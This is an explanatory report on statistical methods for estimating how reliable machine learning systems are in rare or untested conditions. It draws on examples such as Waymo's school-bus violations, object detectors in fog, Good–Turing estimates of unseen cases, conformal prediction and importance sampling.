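*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87, which is the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest drain, which was visible in their X-rays. The score was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a drain. The model therefore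 did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most.

The usual breakdowns by age, sex or hospital would not have separated these two groups. The data set recorded whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether the patient had a drain, so someone who knew what to look for had to go back and label the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggested listing medically important subgroups in advance, looking for common features among the model's errors, and grouping similar images by computer. All three can help, but a very small subgroup may contribute too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.

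For Waymo, stopped school buses were an easy condition to name. American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, and concludes that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

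Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and knew of 12 police citations but no collisions.

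These incidents did not affect Waymo's fleet-wide crash rates because nobody was hit. When CBS News asked about the investigation, the company cited its low rate of injury crashes (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, CBS News, 2025). That rate does not measure whether the cars stop for school buses. A profile would need a separate row for stopping for school buses, with its own definition of failure.

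The row would also need an exposure, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. Waymo has publicly reported only "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, and these violations occurred over about 20 school weeks, the rate was between 2 and 8 per 10,000 encounters. It could well be higher, since other cities may have had violations and some encounters may have been with buses that weren't picking up or dropping off children.

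Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. That comparison has the same gap, because human drivers there meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do.

The problem continued after the software update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a case from January 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. This failure belongs in the same row of the profile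 as the earlier ones, but it had a different cause, and retraining the car's software might not have prevented it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the update was complete. The update may still have helped, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update had lasted nearly a year and the fleet had grown during it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March. Nobody can tell how far the rate fell without the number of encounters in each period.

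### Estimating performance in each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for keeping such rows separately. The assessor divides the system's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a count of successes and failures for each. The method starts every situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so after s successes in n demands, the estimated success rate is:

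(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The method also gives an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (n + 2), which is 1 when there are no records and falls towards zero as the number of records, n, grows. These two numbers summarise a probability distribution for the success rate. The method weights each situation by how often it occurs and carries the uncertainty through the calculation to get an overall figure.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv12, a recent object detector, using 10,000 validation images from a public collection of driving scenes. They counted how many of the people in the images the detector found.

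| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall rate of 65.3 per cent is almost the same as the rate in clear daylight, and fog at dawn or dusk has practically no influence on it. Weighting the situations gives the same overall rate, but about 21 times the uncertainty, because the calculation allows for the sparse situations and for not knowing exactly how often each one occurs. (The success rates look low partly because the count gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as someone directly in front of the car.)

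The uncertainty figure depends only on the number of records, so it cannot replace a confidence interval. Herd and colleagues say that fog at dawn or dusk needs more testing, but the records already support the stronger conclusion that the system detects people less often in those conditions. If the results for the 22 people were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 8 to 45 per cent, well below the overall rate. They may not be independent, though, since several of the people could have appeared in the same image.

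Estimates for sparse situations are also very sensitive to labelling errors. When the system isn't sure which situation it is in, CUBICS divides each result among the possibilities. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it was raining when a failure happened, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. This works if those probabilities are right. Herd and colleagues tested what happens when they are wrong by moving results from clear days into other situations, and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. By their counts, labelling 1 per cent of the clear-day results as fog at dawn or dusk would add about 42 people to that situation, 28 of them detected, and raise its estimated success rate from 25 to 51 per cent.

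With even fewer records, the estimate mostly reflects the imaginary ones. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, so the formula gives a success rate of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 33 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.67. For a situation with no records, it gives 50 per cent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic list of factors would leave many situations with few or no records, and that the overall figure omits situations nobody thought to list. They suggest using hierarchical models for situations with sparse records.

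### Borrowing from similar conditions

A hierarchical model treats the success rates in different conditions as related. If a detector has a success rate between 60 and 70 per cent in every well-recorded condition, a rate of 23 per cent in a condition with only 22 people might be partly bad luck, so the model moves that estimate towards the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between giving every condition the same rate and estimating each one separately.

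In a simple version, m is the average success rate across conditions and k sets how strongly the average counts. The estimate for a condition with s successes in n demands is:

(s + k × m) ÷ (n + k)

This has the same form as the CUBICS formula, in which k is 2 and m is one half, but partial pooling instead estimates both numbers from the other conditions. If the true rates have variance v around their average, then k = m(1 − m) ÷ v − 1. The less the conditions differ, the larger k is and the more each condition's estimate depends on data from the others.

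If the average is 65 per cent and success rates typically differ from it by 5 percentage points, v is 0.05², or 0.0025, and k is 90. The estimate for fog, with five detections out of 22, is then (5 + 58.5) ÷ 112, or 57 per cent. If the rates typically differ from the average by 15 points, k is about 9 and the estimate for fog is 35 per cent. The estimate for clear daylight stays at 65 per cent in both cases, because its 4,242 records far outnumber the borrowed ones.

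On average across many conditions, partial pooling usually gives more accurate estimates than treating each condition separately. But it makes exceptional conditions look more ordinary than they are, and those are the ones that matter to an assessor looking for danger. The value of k also comes mainly from conditions with many records, which tend to be the ordinary ones. Conditions may therefore appear to differ very little when the rare ones differ a lot. In the example, pooling on that basis would make the estimated success rate in fog more than double the observed rate.

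A more selective model uses data from conditions that share some of the same factors. It might estimate the effects of night and rain separately, then combine them to predict rainy nights. Suppose the imaginary detector misses 2 people per 10,000 in dry daylight, 10 on dry nights and 4 in daytime rain. Night multiplies the rate by five and rain doubles it, so the prediction for rainy nights is 20 per 10,000. The table at the start of the report has 50 per 10,000 at rainy junctions at night, based on five misses in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were 20, five or more misses would occur about one time in twenty, so the record alone isn't enough to tell whether rainy nights are worse than the separate effects predict. A pooled estimate would fall between 20 and 50, and it would be too low if headlights reflecting off wet roads caused a problem that neither darkness nor rain causes alone.

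Similar conditions may also require different behaviour. A driverless car can often pass a stopped city bus, but it should wait for a stopped school bus. If an assessor grouped both as stopped buses, thousands of safe passes around city buses would raise the estimated success rate for school buses.

For a condition with no records, the formula returns the average, m. The assessor's estimate for snow then depends entirely on the assumption that snow is like the other conditions, and a learned model may respond differently even to similar inputs.

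### How much of use lies outside the records

An assessor can estimate how often unseen conditions will occur, even without being able to estimate performance in them. That frequency depends on how the rare demands are distributed. Suppose two fleets each meet one surprising demand per 1,000 trips, and their developers fix every kind of surprise once it has appeared. The first fleet's surprises come from ten kinds, while the second's come from 100,000 kinds, each extremely rare.

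| | Ten kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 trips | 1 in 100 million trips |
| Expected surprises in a million trips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0 | about 990 |
| Surprises of unseen kinds in the next million trips | 0 | about 990 |

After a million trips, the first fleet's developers have seen every kind about 100 times and have nothing left to find. The second fleet's developers have fixed nearly 1,000 different problems, but the rate of surprises has fallen by only 1 per cent. Even after 100 million trips, the rate would still be more than a third of what it was at the start. The second distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its rare kinds are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of use.

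Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that driving may be like this, in which case a developer who keeps fixing surprises as they appear may make little progress towards a safe car. Waymo's recalls cover a variety of conditions. Besides the school buses, they concern chains and gates across the road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), a flooded stretch of road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). These four recalls are far too few to reveal the shape of the distribution, and an engineer could have listed all four conditions in advance.

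In the table, the number of kinds the second fleet saw exactly once matches the number of cases still to come from unseen kinds, which suggests a way to measure the tail. The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose the records are n independent demands, and p is the probability that a demand is of a particular kind. That kind is absent from all n records with probability (1 − p)^n. The unseen share is the probability that the next demand is of an absent kind, so its expected value is the sum over all kinds of:

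p × (1 − p)^n

The probability that a kind appears exactly once is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), since its single appearance could be any of the n records. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once. Dividing by n leaves the sum of:

p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The two sums differ only in the exponent, and for a large n this makes almost no difference. Therefore:

unseen share ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of records

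If we remove one record from the log and no other record is of the same kind, that demand would have been new to someone who had only the remaining records. This is true only of records whose kind occurs once, so their share of the log estimates how often the next demand will be of a new kind.

If a log of one million trips contains 400 kinds of trip that occurred exactly once, the unseen share is about 400 ÷ 1,000,000, so about one future trip in 2,500 will be of a kind that the log doesn't contain. The sampling error of this estimate also depends on the number of kinds seen twice. If there are 150 of those, a standard approximation gives an error of √(400 + 2 × 150), or about 26 per million, and an upper confidence bound of about 444 per million.

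Suppose the manufacturer tests a new version of its software on every kind of trip in the log and finds that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000 trips of those kinds. If nobody can rule out failure on the unseen kinds, the assessor has to assume that the software could fail on all of them. That adds as many as 4 failures in 10,000 trips and raises the overall bound to 5 in 10,000. Further tests on the recorded kinds could lower this bound, but not below 4 in 10,000.

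This addition isn't always necessary. If the same version of the software had driven all one million trips without a failure, the rule of three would limit its overall failure probability to 3 in a million. That limit would include failures on kinds it has not met yet, because every kind in the log was new to the fleet at some point and the software dealt with it. The unseen share matters when the evidence about performance comes from tests on known kinds, as it does after every significant update. After Waymo's August release, for example, the old logs could still be used to estimate how often its cars would meet school buses, but not how the cars would behave. School buses would not have counted towards the unseen share, because the fleet had met them many times.

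The estimate depends on the records being independent draws from future use. If 50 cars pass the same unusual roadworks in one week, the log contains 50 trips of that kind, which makes it look common even though next month's roadworks may be different. The number of kinds seen once will then be too low, and so will the estimate of the unseen share. An assessor can reduce this problem by counting the separate sites or days on which each kind appeared. A fleet about to enter a new city cannot use its old logs for this estimate.

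### Blind-spot mass

A kind of demand that appears once in the log no longer counts as unseen, but one record is very little evidence of how the system performs on it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore replaces "never seen" with "seen fewer than τ times". It defines the blind-spot mass as the total probability, in actual use, of all kinds of demand with fewer than τ records. When τ is 1, this is the unseen share.

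If B is the blind-spot mass, the system's overall accuracy is:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-recorded kinds + B × accuracy on the rest

By itself, this formula is only a weighted average, though Pal and colleagues describe it as a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose B is 95 per cent and the model is right 99 per cent of the time on well-recorded kinds. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 5 per cent to nearly 100, depending on how it does on the sparse kinds. The formula gives a ceiling only if there is evidence that the model does badly on sparse kinds, and a model may do well on a rare kind that closely resembles a common one.

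Pal and colleagues found that 94.9 per cent of use falls in kinds with fewer than five records in each of two very different data sets. One contains 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, grouped by activity, sensor angle and intensity of movement. The other contains 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They take the matching figures as evidence that sparse coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

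Pal and colleagues state that they calculated these values by taking each kind's share of the records as its probability. This is not the Good–Turing method, although the paper presents it as such. It gives any kind with no records a probability of zero, so for τ = 1 the estimated unseen share is always zero, however small the data set is. The Good–Turing estimate would be the share of records whose kind occurs only once.

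The difference is smaller for larger thresholds. Good's argument also shows that the kinds seen exactly r times have a combined probability of about (r + 1) × (number of kinds seen r + 1 times) ÷ n. Summing this for r from 0 to 4 gives the share of records whose kind occurs at most five times, whereas the paper's method gives the share whose kind occurs at most four times. The reported 95 per cent is therefore, if anything, slightly too low for the categories that Pal and colleagues chose.

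The larger problem is that the result depends on how the categories are chosen. In the hospital data, 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code with fewer than five records. The other 14 admissions must have come from only one or two codes, since each of those codes had at least five records. Making two codes slightly broader, or adding a few hundred admissions, could change the result considerably. For the wearable sensors, Pal and colleagues divided angle and intensity more finely for this comparison than in the rest of the paper. When they grouped the same recordings by activity alone, the activities they list had between 122 and 307 records each, far above the threshold.

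Anyone can push the figure to 100 per cent by describing each record so precisely that no two are alike, or to zero by putting them all in one category. The match between the two data sets is therefore weak evidence of a general law. It shows that the two sets of categories were about equally detailed for the amount of data available. A blind-spot mass is useful for comparing data sets or deciding where to collect more data, provided the assessor fixes the categories beforehand for reasons related to how the system might fail.

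The threshold also needs a justification. Five demands without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of 45 per cent on the failure probability, which would hardly count as good coverage for anything important. To support the 1 per cent limit in each of the detector's 15,625 conditions, the threshold would have to be 299 demands, with no failures.

### Counting kinds of behaviour in ordinary software

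Software testers have used the same estimate with categories that a computer can assign. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist sampling species. Each input belongs to one or more "species", such as the branches of code it runs. The number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will make the program do something new.

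If no input has caused a failure so far, the chance that the next one will is at most the chance that it reveals a new species, as long as every failure counts as a new species. This condition matters because a line of code may run correctly a million times and fail on one particular value, and that failure would not count as new if the species were lines of code. The limit applies only to inputs the fuzzer generates, which may be very different from what users enter.

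Many fuzzers favour inputs that resemble their recent discoveries, so the distribution of inputs changes during the test. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that this change biases estimates that assume a fixed distribution.

A learned detector normally runs the same sequence of calculations on every image, and only the numbers change, so branches of code are of little use as categories. The categories have to come from a description of the scene. If that description doesn't record whether a school bus's stop arm is out, and the log already contains many parked buses, the first bus with its arm out will look like a familiar case.

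## Why results on tested inputs do not settle untested ones

A driverless car that waits for one stopped school bus may drive around the next, even if an assessor has put both buses in the same category. Any finite test leaves cases like the second bus untested. In ordinary software, engineers can work out what the program will do in many of these cases by reasoning about the program.

Suppose a billing program adds a late fee when a payment arrives more than 14 days after its due date. Payments can arrive on hundreds of different days, but a tester may need to try only days 14 and 15, which testers call boundary values. Under the requirement, the fee should start on day 15. Anyone who reads the code can see that one comparison decides whether to add it, so a payment on day 40 will follow the same path as one on day 15.

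Adelard points out that this works only if testers can identify the boundaries and predict what happens between them, and that both can be impossible for a learned model. Nobody can say exactly how much of a person a parked van must hide before a miss becomes acceptable, so the pedestrian detector has no equivalent of day 14. A detector that finds someone at 20 and 30 metres may still miss the same person at 25, because no readable rule connects the three results. Adelard notes that defects in AI models have turned up far from any boundary where an engineer would expect them. In a model that controls machinery, the same irregularity can turn slight noise in a steady signal into oscillation.

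The failure rates in earlier sections are still valid despite this. If an assessor draws 3,000 demands at random from real use and sees no failures, the upper bound of one in a thousand holds however erratic the model is, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the model treats neighbouring inputs. But the bound applies only to the whole mix of demands, not to a particular untested image or to a condition that appeared in only two of the 3,000. Learned models usually treat similar inputs alike, but an assessor can't tell where the exceptions are.

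### Models with equal scores

Developers usually train a model on part of a data set and test it on the rest. Adelard accepts a good test score as evidence that the model fits the data, but not that it will behave as intended in use, because both parts share the same gaps and quirks. Suppose everyone in a collection of street scenes casts a shadow. One model might learn to recognise bodies, and another upright shapes with shadows attached. Both would get the same test score, but the second would miss people on overcast days.

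Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the training procedure don't determine which of many equally good models will result. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 by training models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. In one example, models that detected eye disease in retinal photographs scored similarly on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

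D'Amour and colleagues concluded that developers should judge models by stress tests as well as by ordinary test scores. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists three kinds: measuring performance separately for subgroups, such as children; testing on data from elsewhere, such as another city; and changing one detail of an input, such as the colour of a coat, to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) extends the idea by looking for the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. Inputs on which several retrained copies disagree are good ones to test first, since the training data evidently did not determine the answer there. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies learned from the same data and may share a mistake.

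The random seed also affects comparisons on familiar data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the usual sampling error in medical imaging, and finds in simulations that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another. For example, suppose retraining shifts each model's accuracy by a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference between single copies of two models then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. Even with an unlimited test set, a lead of less than about 2.8 points could easily be due to the seed. A hospital can ignore this variation for familiar images if it will use the exact copy it tested, but not if it expects the maker to retrain the model every few months.

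Some stress tests can predict how performance will change in a new setting. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested classifiers on generated chest X-rays that show how an image might have looked if, say, a different scanner had taken it. Performance changed in the same direction on the generated images as on real ones in every comparison between scanners, and in 83 per cent of the comparisons between demographic groups. This is encouraging for changes that someone has already identified, but the generator has to learn what the other scanner's images look like, so the method can't supply an X-ray from a machine that nobody has used yet.

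### Different wordings of the same request

A language model tested on a question in one format may perform differently on the same question in another. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported a 76-point difference between equivalent prompt formats for LLaMA-2-13B, caused by changes such as spacing, punctuation and capital letters. That model is far behind today's leading models, so the figure is no guide to how much those vary. However, Sclar and colleagues also found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to format, and Zhao, writing in 2026, still counts changes of wording among the difficulties in assessing language models. An assessor should therefore measure the effect of such changes on the model version named in the claim.

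Zhao proposes measuring what he calls local probabilistic robustness. For one task, this is the probability that the model responds acceptably to a randomly chosen version of the request. Suppose customers ask the billing service about late fees in three ways:

| Wording | Share of customers | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full, tidy sentences | 20% | 1% |
| Short or abbreviated | 70% | 2% |
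| Two questions run together | 10% | 15% |

The failure probability for this task is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 3.1 per cent. A tester who wrote every question in tidy sentences would find a failure rate of 1 per cent and conclude that the service met its limit of 2.5 per cent. Drawing the test questions from real customers' messages avoids this error because the questions then keep the customers' wording.

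### Filling the gaps with small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied a similar idea to classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method. It tests the model on many inputs between the recorded ones, in four steps:

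1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance between records with different labels guides the choice of size.
2. Estimate the share of demands that falls in each cell, by spreading the weight of each operating record smoothly over its surroundings.
3. Generate random inputs in each cell, run the model on them and count the errors. The records in the cell supply the correct label. If there are none, treat the model's own most frequent answer as correct. If the records in a cell have different labels, assume that the model always fails there.
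4. Weight each cell's failure probability by its share of use and add up the results, along with their uncertainties.

Their main example uses points on a square with sides of length 1, in two classes that could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers made each cell 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The next table shows the results for this example, two other artificial data sets, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

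| Data | Error on test set | Average error across cells | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the artificial data, the weighted estimate is below the test error, nearly ten times lower in the sparse case. This is suspicious because the test error is already a direct estimate of the same failure probability if the test points are a fair sample of use, as the method assumes its data to be. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the robustness of these models, but the third step could also produce them. If the model mislabels every point in an empty cell, its most frequent answer there is wrong, yet the method treats that answer as correct and counts no errors.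 Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense. Dong and colleagues concede that the rule is a strong assumption if there are regions where the model does very badly, which are the regions an assessor most needs to find.

The upper bounds don't allow for this. In the main example, the estimate is 0.4891 per cent and the published 97.5 per cent bound is 0.4899 per cent. The paper's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.88 per cent with the published variance of 0.000004. The published variances are probably standard deviations, since reading them that way reproduces the published bound. Both bounds are well below the observed test error of 1.8 per cent.

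For the images, the weighted estimates are higher than the test error because the method tests altered versions of each picture, and the classifiers often fail on them. The estimate for CIFAR-10 is nearly three times the test error. Which figure better predicts performance in use depends on whether real cameras produce such alterations. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which amounts to independent noise in every pixel, but fog or low sun changes many pixels together.

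### What breaks in high dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range into just two parts would give 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Nobody could test them all, and almost all would be empty.

The first version of the method compresses each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10, and divides the compressed space into cells. It then tests only the most-used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, testing them one after another would take about 20 and 43 hours. The assessor still has to assume something about the untested cells. If the tested cells cover 99 per cent of use, assuming failure in all the others adds one percentage point to the estimated probability of failure.

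In the extended version, Dong and colleagues instead pick records at random and test a small region around each. This takes less computation, but it leaves out the space between those regions, which the method was meant to cover. It also seems to count frequency twice. Suppose 90 of 100 records come from daylight and ten from night, and the two conditions take up equal parts of the compressed space. A random selection of records already gives night its proper share of 10 per cent. The published formula then weights each record by how common its surroundings are, 0.9 for day and 0.1 for night. The total weights become 81 for day and 1 for night, so night's share falls to 1.2 per cent. If the records are a fair sample of use, the unweighted average would be the better estimate, especially for rare conditions.

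Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment, and on a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. For each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training lowered the underwater robot's estimated failure probability. It reduced the wheeled robot's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Testing around known images is useful for comparisons like these, but it gives much weaker support for a claim about images unlike any in the records.

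### Whether the model's confidence can mark the gaps

An assessor might not need to know how a model behaves on every input if the model could indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Adelard describes three common ways to get a confidence score: training the model to produce one, measuring the strength of its output signal, and checking whether the output stays the same for similar inputs. It advises operators not to rely on any of them during use, because a score that comes from the model is subject to the same doubts as the model's answers.

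Developers can compare the scores with results. A model is calibrated if its scores match its success rates, so it is right on 90 per cent of the outputs it scores at 0.9. If it is right on only 80 per cent, the developer can adjust the scores using data with known answers. Calibration answers part of Adelard's objection, but only on average. Suppose that 90 per cent of the outputs with a score of 0.9 come from clear weather, where the detector is right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest come from fog, where it is right 18 per cent of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.9, so the score is calibrated even though it is badly misleading in fog.

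Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee by allowing the model to list more than one answer. Suppose a developer has 999 images with known labels that were not used in training. For each image, the developer subtracts the model's score for the correct label from 1, so a low score gives a high result. The developer then takes the 950th smallest result as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the system lists every label that scores at least 0.2 for each new image. A clear image might produce only "person", while a difficult one might produce both "person" and "no person", which leaves open whether a person is present.

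The list will contain the correct label at least 95 per cent of the time, however bad the model is, although many of a bad model's lists will contain every label. The proof requires the old and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same operational profile meet this condition. When the developer sorts the new image's surprise value with the other 999, it is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of taking one of the first 950 places, which are within the threshold.

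The guarantee fails if the images stop being exchangeable, for example when snow arrives and the 999 images contain none. Even without such a change, the guarantee covers only the average over all demands. If rainy nights make up 5 per cent of use, the lists could be right 99 per cent of the time elsewhere and only 19 per cent on rainy nights, and still average 95 per cent.

A developer can set a separate threshold for each condition, but needs records from each one. A 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 labelled examples per condition, and a 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99. Herd and colleagues had images of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. That would be enough for a 95 per cent guarantee but not a 99 per cent one, and only if those images were exchangeable with future ones.

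No method can offer a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual input without further assumptions. Suppose a group of very similar images makes up one demand in 100,000. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the developer's 999 images belongs to the group. If none does, the records are the same whether the group's correct label is "person" or "no person", and so is the list the system produces. To include the correct label 95 per cent of the time whichever it is, the system would have to list both labels nearly nine times in ten. An assessor could avoid this problem by assuming that such a group behaves like its neighbours, but Adelard says that assumption may fail.

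Signals from inside a language model have a similar weakness. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is reliable. The probes did worse on data unlike their training data, and this held across different random seeds. A probe can still be useful on familiar questions, but its performance is uncertain on unfamiliar ones, where an assessor most needs a warning.

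### Proofs and explanations

The strongest reply to the problem of opacity is that a neural network is a mathematical function that can be inspected in full. Formal verification uses this to prove statements about every input in a region, including untested ones. In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. With so few inputs, engineers could specify what the network should do across whole ranges of them and then prove whether it did.

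Dong and colleagues name the size of the model and the number of inputs as the main limits on such proofs. Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but usually only for small changes to one image at a time. Such a proof covers very little of the surrounding space. For example, if a tool proves that a classifier's answer for an MNIST digit stays the same across 99 per cent of a cell's width in each of the 784 pixels, the proven region is 0.99^784, or about 0.04 per cent, of the cell's volume.

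A proof of this kind also shows only that the label doesn't change, not that it is correct. Dong and colleagues remark that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust. Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian. No such definition exists, and none exists for helpful answers to billing questions. For large language models, this is an obstacle to proving reliability in addition to their size.

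Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained model produces its answers. Some small models, such as short decision trees, can be read directly. For larger models, researchers can trace some of the computation. In 2025, a team at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, and showed, for example, that it chose rhyming words in advance when writing verse. Adelard's view that current technology can't provide a meaningful explanation of why a larger model produced a particular output is therefore somewhat too strong, though the team reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

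A correct explanation of why a model gave one answer covers only the input that was tested. To extend it to other inputs, a researcher has to show that the same mechanism operates there and that no other mechanism overrides it. Interpretability is therefore better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a researcher finds that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's name printed on the image, they can predict errors at other hospitals before anyone tests the model there. Finding no such shortcut is much weaker evidence that the model will work at those hospitals, because the researcher may have understood only part of the model.

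## Searching for rare failures and converting them into operating rates

Engineers can find failures by testing cases they suspect will cause them, including cases that would take years to arise in ordinary use, but the share of those tests that fail is not the failure rate in use. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware in 33 simulated cases in which a pedestrian crosses the road away from a crossing. They ran each case three times, and in 26 of the 33 the car hit the pedestrian at least once. Their method picks more cases from the dangerous combinations of speed and distance, so the car would not necessarily hit 79 per cent of jaywalkers in ordinary use.

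### Weighting each failure by how often it would occur

Importance sampling is a statistical method for turning such results into a failure probability. The tester runs dangerous demands more often than they occur in use, then multiplies each failure by a weight:

weight = frequency in use ÷ frequency in testing

Suppose that one in a million of the pedestrian detector's encounters is with a person lying in the road at night. The manufacturer stages this hazard with dummies in half of 1,000 tests and draws the other 500 tests at random from ordinary encounters. The detector misses ten of the dummies and makes no other mistakes. Each miss has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 2 in a million. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights divided by the number of tests:

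10 × 0.000002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00000002

That is 2 in 100 million. The raw share of failed tests, 1 in 100, is 500,000 times as high. Without staging the hazard, the manufacturer would have needed about 500 million encounters to see ten such misses.

The method works because it leaves the failure probability unchanged. That probability is the sum of P(x) × F(x) over all demands, where P(x) is how often demand x occurs in use and F(x) is the chance of failure on it. If Q(x) is how often the tester picks x, then multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives:

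p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) ÷ Q(x)] × F(x)

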